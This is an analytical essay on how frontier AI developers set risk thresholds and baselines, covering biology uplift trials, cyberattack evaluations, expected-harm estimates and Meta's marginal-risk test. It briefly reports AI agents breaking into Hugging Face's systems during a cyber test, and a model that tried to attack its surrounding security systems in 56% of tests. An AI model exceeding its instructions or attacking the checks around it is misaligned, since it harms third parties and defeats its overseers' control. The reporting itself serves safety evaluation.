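Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. The AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some people hardly used the models and 40% never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them identify problems. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and the eighth week, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

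An average over 77 novices may therefore understate what a determined attacker could do. Vaccaro and colleagues think the most capable malicious user is the one that matters, and recommend varying how much training and practice participants get to see how much uplift rises. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The models were also often wrong. In the DNA task, the AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to get the correct ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

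One explanation of the trial's result is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily supply. If so, better models would help only a little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat transcripts in 2026 and found frequent incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. That removes one cause of failure, but it doesn't show whether more novices would succeed.

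Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as a protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. But assembling DNA and producing the virus stopped most people in both groups.

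### Why novices gained more on screen

The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, published the same month, found a much larger uplift. It used many of the same models, so better models cannot explain the difference. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI.

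Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The reported figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. At a baseline of 5%, it corresponds to a plain ratio of accuracies of about 3.5, with an interval of about 2.4 to 5.3. Using the plain ratio doesn't change the verdicts on a doubling or a fivefold gain. The gain also crosses the 10-point threshold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%.

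The control group in this trial had weaker protection against contamination. Participants avoided Google's AI summaries by searching in the "Web" tab. The researchers relied mainly on participants having little reason to cheat, since most of those answering written questions were hourly staff who got no bonus for correct answers. Cheating by the control group would have made the uplift look smaller, so it can't explain the large result.

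There are several likely reasons why people gained less at the bench. A test question describes the problem in an expert's words and includes the relevant details, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and work out which details matter before a model can help. On screen, a participant can also copy a model's answer without understanding it, while in the laboratory they have to carry out the procedure themselves.

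Repeated attempts can also shrink the ratio. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of success per attempt with the internet and 17% with AI. After 20 independent attempts the chances are 64% and 98%, a ratio of only 1.5. Participants in the laboratory could keep trying for weeks, and more than half of the internet group eventually succeeded at growing cells, so repeated attempts may have shrunk the ratio for that task. They can't explain the results on the core tasks, because most people in both groups never succeeded at those.

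One of Zhang and colleagues' tests shows how much the baseline matters. Everyone doing a long virology task received the scientific paper describing the method, and the internet group scored 58% against 53% for the AI group. Much of the usual uplift may come from AI helping people find the right source, which they did not need to do here. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the evidence is weak.

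*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, interprets the two trials as evidence that uplift may be much greater for digital than for physical work. That is the most natural reading, but the trials differed in participants, tasks and measures, and their intervals overlap slightly, from about 2.4 to 2.6. A direct test would give the same novices both the questions and the bench work.

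### No laboratory trial of 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. SecureBio and RAND's November 2026 analysis still used the transcripts from 2025. The best laboratory evidence is therefore more than a year old and is of little use for judging how much current models help.

Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, explains the delay in a post for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. He proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are still reliable. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone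 can download the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a statistical formula to predict each new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passes a threshold. Fitting such a formula requires results from several trials of different models. These don't exist yet, because there has been only one large laboratory trial and its participants mixed the models freely.

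The trial did establish a baseline for later ones. Righetti says, for example, that a future gain of 15 percentage points would now be easier to interpret. A 15-point gain over the internet group's 6.6% would mean a ratio of about 3.3, between the 2.8 that Anthropic called acceptable for written plans and the 5 it called alarming.

Turning such a result into a level of risk would still take a further step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably expected much of that risk to come from sources that helping novices would not change, such as laboratory accidents and trained attackers. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results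 and each other's forecasts.

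## Thresholds with and without a baseline: cyberattack capability at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A model with access to the right software can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself, whereas in biology it can only help a person who does the laboratory work. Testers can therefore put the model in a simulated network and see how far it gets, which takes less time than a trial with novices. All members of the Frontier Model Forum treat advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, but the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that thresholds for them can be difficult to set and evaluate. OpenAI and Google, both members, chose different kinds of threshold, one relative to a baseline and the other absolute.

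### An ability or an added harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are in the same April 2025 framework as its biological one, but they do not mention the tools of 2021 or any other baseline. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (well-protected) targets or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

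Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the cyber threshold covers a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the comparison is with a world "without generative AI", which makes it a pre-AI baseline. The newer version of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2026) still has a critical level for cyberattacks.

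| | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describes | What the model can do | What the model can do | How much harm the model adds |
| Baseline | None named | None named | No generative AI |
| Safeguards against misuse | Before release | During development and before release | Before release |

OpenAI's wording still implies some comparison. A bottleneck exists only if attackers have no other way around it. Whether a target counts as "hardened" depends on how good defences are at the time, so a model that can break into hardened targets now may not be able to once defences improve. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI describes cyber risk in relative terms, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. But OpenAI does not have to estimate what attackers could do without a model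 to decide whether it is High or Critical.

OpenAI probably left the baseline out because comparing a novice with and without the model makes little sense when the model can attack on its own.

Google DeepMind also uses added harm in its 2025 threshold for CBRN weapons, which covers a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in set scenarios, with "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) used the same phrase for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. In November 2025 it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN threshold. In April 2026 it added a lower warning level, the Tracked Capability Level, for CBRN weapons but not for cyberattacks.

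Google DeepMind applies a second baseline, the capabilities of other public models, when it decides whether a model that has crossed a threshold is safe enough to release. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. A model could therefore cross the threshold because it adds a lot compared with a world without AI, yet be released with weaker safeguards because similar models are already public. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to relax its requirements when a competitor releases a dangerous model.

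### The same simulated attack under different rules

In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. On one set of capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles with a hidden answer, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

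In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues compare the two on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has used this test to track successive models.

| Model | Whole attack completed | Average steps completed | Who reported the completions |
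| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | 22 | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts | 22 | AISI |

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank them with confidence. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, in April, found three complete attacks in ten attempts. The ranking also depends on the measure, because the two models are level on the average number of steps completed.

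OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and gave vetted users wider access through a separate programme. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. Its May 2025 policy had described cyberattack abilities as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic kept testing its models for these abilities, but no result could require it to add safeguards. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same ability led to different responses because only one company had a threshold.

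The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. OpenAI had been treating models as High since February, two months before any model completed the simulated attack, so GPT-5.5's score was not the first trigger for its safeguards. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Anthropic, like Google later, worried about whom to give its Mythos models to. But Anthropic had made no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

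Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for every company. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole simulated attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, was distinguishable from zero. The threshold has to include the budget because models do better the longer they can work. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

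They require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, a standard interval for success rates, to be above zero so that one lucky attempt does not decide the verdict. But the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky attempt would still decide it. In ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the threshold about 40% of the time, and a model with a rate of 20% would stay under it about 11% of the time. Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would fix this, but then only Mythos Preview, whose lower end is about 26%, would cross. GPT-5.5's lower end is about 3%.

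### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

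The evidence that OpenAI published came from its own tests:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training.
- OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less computation.
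- In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and produced working attacks on both.

The threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and the announcement describes two, a browser and an operating system. Two may be enough if they are hard enough targets to represent the rest, but that is a judgement, and another company could apply the same threshold to the same results and rate the model only High. A threshold without a baseline avoids the problem of choosing a control group, but its wording can still be vague.

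OpenAI judged that its safeguards were sufficient to release Astra to the public even though the model had crossed the threshold. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, two days after the classification. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

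OpenAI also had to consider attacks that nobody had asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test. Astra was not involved. A threshold based on ability covers such a case, but one based on uplift fits it badly because there was no human attacker for the model to help. OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models have to address both malicious users and models that exceed their instructions.

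But a model's ability doesn't show how likely it is to misbehave. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra, the model rated Critical, never did, so the thresholds would rank the two models in the opposite order from this test.

NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI has since rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical when releasing it to a few vetted customers on 5 November. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber only High. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so if its leading models all stay at that level, the classification will no longer show which of them are more dangerous.

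### The expected-harm formula

Google DeepMind's wording refers to "expected harm" but includes no way to calculate it. Anterola and colleagues use much the same product as the one behind Anthropic's uplift ratios: attempts per year (N) times the chance of success (P) times the average damage of a success (h). They calculate this expected harm with and without AI for each kind of attack, and take the difference:

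added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. Adding up the results for all kinds of attack gives the total.

Suppose that without AI, criminals make a million attempts at some type of cyberattack each year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The expected harm is $500 million a year. With AI, they make 1.1 million attempts and 6% succeed, so the expected harm is $660 million. That is an increase of $160 million, or about a third, although the chance of success rose by only one percentage point.

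An uplift trial would probably miss a rise from 5% to 6%, because it would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial would also miss the extra 100,000 attempts.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to a model that is as capable as Mythos Preview and available to anyone through a paid online service. For the harm without AI, they used Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. The estimate covers direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but not stolen trade secrets or damaged reputations.

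The result was about $68 billion of added harm per year, with nearly $50 billion from common crime by low-skilled attackers and about $18 billion from more capable ones. The ratio of harm with AI to harm without it is only about 1.14. The first row of the table below is their example, and the other two are invented.

| Yearly harm without AI | Ratio | Added harm per year | Doubling? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
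| $500 billion | 1.14 | $68 billion | no |
| $10 billion | 2 | $10 billion | yes |
| $1 billion | 5 | $4 billion | yes |

A threshold of twice the baseline would allow the model that does by far the most damage. A threshold of $1 billion in added harm would catch all three models. The researchers took that figure, which they use for comparison, from a California law that applies it to a single incident, whereas they estimate a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. They note that a model that passes $1 billion in this way has not necessarily met the legal definition.

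OpenAI sets a much higher limit. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage", so the $68 billion would not be severe. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold includes the phrase "severe scale" but no figure, so it is unclear from the wording alone whether this model would cross it.

### How far to trust the $68 billion

Anterola and colleagues describe all their inputs as their own assumptions, chosen "for illustration". The most important is the baseline, which Lukosiute and colleagues put at $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm is proportional to the baseline, so it ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion. A baseline of only the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 would give about $2.3 billion. If the other assumptions are about right, open access adds more than $1 billion in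 harm a year with any of these baselines.

There are several reasons to doubt these estimates. The researchers divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack so that the parts would add up to the total, so the large share for common crime results from their own choices. The baseline is meant to exclude AI, but an estimate published in early 2026 may already include harm that AI helped cause. The researchers also had no direct evidence of how success on a simulated network translates into success against real companies.

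The researchers' estimate of $68 billion in added harm leaves out defenders. A model that finds security flaws can also help companies repair them, and the researchers believe defensive AI is most advanced against the common crimes that make up most of their total. The added harm would fall to about $43 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the added common crime, and to about $18 billion if it cancelled all of it. The true figure could also be higher than $68 billion, because the researchers assume that AI adds attempts in proportion to the number people already make, and models working on their own might make far more.

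Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biology and worked out how the chance of success would depend on each stage of an attack, but they found too little evidence to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage. Biological attacks are so rare that there is no counterpart to the $500 billion figure. Google DeepMind uses nearly the same wording for cyber and biological threats, although the quantity it refers to can be estimated roughly for cyberattacks and hardly at all for biological attacks.

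### Which form is better

OpenAI's form of threshold is easier to check. An independent tester who has the model, the simulated network and an agreed budget can repeat the test and compare the results, without estimating how many criminals there are or what tools they already use. But this requires the threshold to refer to such a test, and OpenAI's doesn't. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague. It also warns that models could greatly strengthen human attackers before automating anything. OpenAI's phrase "including by automating" leaves room to count such help, but makes the threshold even harder to apply.

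The $68 billion example supports this worry. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from low-skilled crime, while OpenAI's examples of High capability involve well-protected targets and useful security flaws. A weaker model that made common fraud slightly more successful could cause billions of dollars of damage without coming close to the High threshold.

OpenAI's form of threshold has the same weakness as Task C in the first section, because a model that finds 100 serious flaws in a program looks just as dangerous even if attackers' existing tools already find 95 of them. The risk also depends on who gets the model first. NDTV reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. An attacker with the same model a month later would find fewer flaws,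 but the ability is Critical under OpenAI's thresholds in both months.

A threshold based on added harm can account for all of this, including how a company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for one limited to vetted users, and higher for a model anyone can download and modify. The factor would have to be under about 1.5% to bring the added harm from $68 billion to below $1 billion.

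Outsiders cannot tell 1% from 2%, because that would require data on how often the company approves a criminal by mistake, how often users get around its safeguards and how well it protects the model from theft, most of which only the company has. A company that wanted to stay under the threshold could do so by choosing slightly more optimistic numbers. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The company concedes in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

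Publishing a longer safety report doesn't necessarily make the results easier to interpret. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026 and gave access first to trusted cyber defenders. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses cyberattacks and CBRN weapons separately. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts 217 pages in the report and notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of its thresholds, but he often could not tell what the scores meant.

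Anterola and colleagues estimate harm to decide which abilities need a threshold and how tightly to restrict access, then define the threshold as a fixed result on the simulated network. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* made a similar recommendation in 2024. This is probably the best use of such uncertain estimates, since an error would put a threshold in the wrong place but would not let a company argue that each new model falls below it.

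They also argue that their lowest threshold doesn't depend on the harm estimate, because a model's first complete attack is an important change however much harm it does. This argument protects the threshold from doubts about the $68 billion estimate, but it removes the main reason to believe that a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards when it first completes an attack.

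## Comparison with AI models already available: Meta's "uniquely enable" test

In most of the trials described so far, the control group had no access to AI models. Attackers today do have access, so a developer can reasonably ask what a new model adds to those already available. In February 2025, Meta based its strictest threshold on this question. A model crossed that threshold only if nothing else could take its place.

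### Meta's thresholds of 2025

Meta (2025) started from outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, Meta wrote threat scenarios describing how someone might cause it. A model's level depended on how much it helped with a scenario.

| Level | Test | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development |
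| High | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release |

Meta added in its glossary that a model is critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a but-for test, under which an act counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. A model is therefore not critical if an adequate substitute exists.

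Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task with the internet, and a 40% chance with either of two equally good models from different companies. The first model released adds 35 percentage points. Once both are public, removing either one changes nothing, so neither uniquely enables the task, although together they still add 35 points. The threshold therefore applies to the company that releases first but not to the one that follows. Read literally, it wouldn't apply to the first company either, because some novices succeed without any model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test.

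The High level required less but used a similar baseline. Meta measured uplift against a control group with "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". In the example, the second company's trial would find no uplift, and its model would count as Moderate. Meta also set no number for "significant" because it judged that the science of testing could not yet support one.

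Meta also used a baseline to decide which dangers to consider. Like OpenAI, it considered only "net new" outcomes, but it did not specify a date for the existing tools that served as the baseline. Meta could therefore have argued that an outcome was no longer new once other companies' models had made it achievable.

### The wording since April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document in April 2026. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in it. A model can be a material factor even if another model would have served as well, so it no longer automatically falls below the threshold because an equally capable model is available. "Uniquely enable" remains one of two ways to reach the Critical level, but Meta dropped the sentence about "this particular model".

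| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | Would uniquely enable a scenario | Could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| "Net new" outcomes | Not achievable with existing tools and resources | Not achievable with existing tools and resources "without access to general-purpose AI" |
| Comparison in cyberattack scenarios | Price of services on the black market | What is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities" |
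| Control group in uplift studies | Has existing AI models | Has existing AI models |

Meta thus moved to a pre-AI baseline to decide which outcomes count and to describe cyberattacks, but kept a post-AI baseline for its experiments. The two baselines can lead to conflicting conclusions. If novices succeeded 10% of the time with the internet, 30% with existing models and 34% with Meta's new model, the new model would add 24 points over the pre-AI baseline, which looks substantial, but Meta's uplift study would report a gain of 4 points. The framework does not specify which figure to use.

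The conflict matters only when Meta runs such a study. For cyberattacks, Meta first tests models on simple hacking puzzles with a fixed threshold. A model stays at the lowest level if, in every category, its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten attempts is below 75%. A model that solves a puzzle in 13% of single attempts would reach 75% over ten. This test uses no baseline, although Meta compares models with human experts on harder tasks.

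Meta also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". More models should now cross the thresholds, but crossing one restricts the company less. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "more rigorous". That description fits the change to the main test, but it fits the uplift studies less well because their baseline stayed the same. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta applied the framework to a new model and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

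The thresholds may have changed again. Meta's October announcement *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" but does not describe the framework's thresholds.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. Microsoft and Amazon are two of them, and their wording covers different things.

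Microsoft first tests what a model can do and then makes a wider judgement about risk, which includes what the model adds to "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". Open-weights models are an attacker's strongest substitutes for the model being assessed, because anyone can download them, run them privately and train away their safeguards. Since the comparison is with what is "currently" available, the baseline changes as new models and tools are released.

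Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". A rival's chatbot is arguably an existing tool, but Amazon's only example is internet search. When Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model against this threshold, they gave the control group only internet search, though Amazon's wording would also have allowed another company's chatbot. With a chatbot, the control group would probably have planned better attacks, and the model might then not have passed the margin in the radiological domain, the only one where it did.

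Some of these companies also reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival does, but these clauses affect how a company responds when a model crosses a threshold, not whether the model crosses it.

### The case for counting existing models

The reasoning behind these baselines comes from a debate about open models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much downloadable models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They proposed six steps for answering the question:

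1. Identify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Collect evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper applied the steps to several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research at the time was insufficient to tell how large the marginal risk was. It showed that most studies had skipped some of the steps. It did not show that open models are safe, although people sometimes cite it as if it had.

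The argument for measuring marginal risk is strong when a good substitute is freely available. If attackers can already download a model that gives them a 30% chance of success, a company that withholds an equally capable model doesn't lower that chance. It does deprive everyone else of the new model, including biologists who would have used it to develop vaccines.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts this reasoning for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. The reasoning fits less well where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that acts against its operators, because there is no earlier risk to subtract. The paper also finds it unclear whether the baseline can include current AI systems, a company's own earlier models, or systems that competitors are expected to release. If expected systems count, each company could behave recklessly partly because it believes the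 others will.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote for policymakers deciding how to treat a whole category of models. A company that uses the same comparison in a threshold repeats it for each release, and the baseline has usually risen since the previous one.

### Ten small steps

Suppose each new model raises the risk of some attack to 20% above what it was with earlier models, and all the models remain available to attackers. After ten releases the risk is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times what it was without AI.

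| Release | Risk compared with the previous model | Risk compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 6 | 1.2 times | 3.0 times |
| 9 | 1.2 times | 5.2 times |
| 10 | 1.2 times | 6.2 times |

With a pre-AI baseline, the fourth release crosses a threshold of twice the baseline. The sixth passes 2.8 times the baseline and the ninth passes 5 times, the two ratios that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. With a baseline that includes the previous model, none of the ten releases crosses any of these thresholds.

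Developers would also struggle to detect any single step. If the chance of success starts at 10%, the first model raises it to 12%. An uplift trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. After ten releases the chance is 62%, and a trial with fewer than 20 people per group could detect the difference from 10%. Ten companies could therefore each run an honest trial and find no significant uplift over existing models, even though their releases together had a large effect.

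Whether a sixfold increase matters depends on the starting point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The increases may also be smaller than the example assumes, because defences can improve between releases. Kapoor and colleagues included defences in their framework for this reason. If better defences removed 10% of the risk after each release, the risk would grow by a net 8% per release and still double in ten releases (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.2). To keep the risk constant, defences would have to remove about 17% of it after each release.

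Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern. It defines a post-AI baseline as one that includes "the most risk-enabling models already available", so a single dangerous release raises the baseline for everyone. If the model is open, the change is permanent because its developer cannot recall the copies. The least careful company in the industry then determines how dangerous other companies' models may become before anyone has to act.

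A rolling baseline also lets a company avoid a threshold by splitting up its releases. Suppose the threshold applies to any release that adds 20% or more to the risk. A company with a model that adds 50% could divide the improvement among three releases that each add about 14%, and none would reach the threshold. A limit per year instead of per release would prevent this, but it would still apply to one company at a time. If six companies each release two models a year and each model adds 5%, the risk grows by about 80% a year.

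### When another model is a real substitute

The case for a post-AI baseline depends on the assumption that attackers who can't use one model will use another. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to hold. They wrote the conditions to test when a company could weaken its safeguards without adding to total risk, but the same conditions determine whether a rival's model belongs in the baseline.

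A model that is already available can make another model's safeguards redundant only if attackers know about it. Suppose an obscure model gives anyone who uses it a 30% chance of success, but only one attacker in five has heard of it. The rest try an equally capable famous model, whose safeguards reduce their chance to 5%. The average chance of success is 10% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). If the famous model's developer drops its safeguards because an equal model is already available, the average rises to 30%. A trial that gave the control group the obscure model would have found no uplift, since the researchers would have told every participant about it.

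Switching must also be easy. A downloadable model may require expensive hardware and some technical skill, so an attacker who uses a chatbot every day might not manage to switch. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable.

They think the third condition is unlikely to hold, which is that having both models gives an attacker no advantage over having one. Suppose a task has two stages. Model A succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 20%, while Model B has the reverse success rates. Either model alone gives an 18% chance of completing the task, so comparing them would show no difference, but an attacker with both has an 81% chance. A trial would detect this advantage only if the treatment group had Model A as well as Model B. Meta's 2026 framework takes this problem into account, since the company may test how risks arise when someone divides a task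 between several models.

The developer also has to know what the rival's model can do. Developers find it hard to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. For a competitor's model, they may have only a press release or scores from tests run differently. Overestimating the rival's model raises the baseline and makes the developer's own model look safer, and commercial pressure would encourage this error.

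For some harms, a new model adds risk even when similar models are already available. Williams and colleagues give the example of chatbots that harm users' mental health, where each additional model with weak safeguards exposes more people. Similarly, they argue that two models that each have a 1% chance of causing loss of control could together have about a 2% chance.

A second laboratory working with a dangerous virus can add nearly as much risk as the first. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of a leak every month, one has an 11% chance of at least one leak in a year, and two have a 21% chance. Yet Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes regard the added risk as fairly low when several laboratories already study the same virus. A rolling baseline works for an attacker who needs only one good source of advice, but it is misleading when each new source of risk adds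 a separate chance of an accident.

Other industries compare new products with existing ones. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rule works because a new train usually replaces an old one, so passengers end up at least as safe as before. A new AI model, however, is added to the existing ones, and an attacker can choose among them all. Williams and colleagues add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

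### Small shares of a large risk

Another problem with Meta's 2025 test is that a but-for test can clear everyone who contributed to a harm. Williams and colleagues borrow a legal example in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts abandon the but-for test in such cases and hold every owner liable.

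The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50% chance of releasing a model that leads to a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If one company stops, the chance falls to 75%, so each company can describe its marginal risk as 12.5 points. If each company's chance were only 5%, the combined chance would be about 14%, and stopping one company would remove 4.5 points, almost all of that company's own risk. A company's marginal risk is much smaller than its own risk only when the other companies are already very dangerous, so a large gap between the two is a poor reason for reassurance.

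In practice the risks are probably not independent, because the companies build their models in similar ways. That makes the marginal figure even less informative. If all three models were certain to turn out alike, the total risk would be 50% and each company's marginal risk would be zero.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that these figures still describe one company's choice correctly. If the others continue anyway, stopping reduces the chance by only 12.5 percentage points in the first case and by nothing in the last. But the calculation treats the other companies' behaviour as fixed, although each may be making the same calculation about the rest. A company that holds back might persuade others to do the same or a government to require it, and uplift trials don't measure that effect.

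A better reply is that a baseline without AI becomes outdated, just as one fixed to a past year does, and would eventually flag even weak models. A developer needs to know both how far the total risk has risen and how much one more release would add. Alaga and Chen recommend that companies state which kind of baseline they use, share more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. They don't ask companies to give up post-AI baselines.

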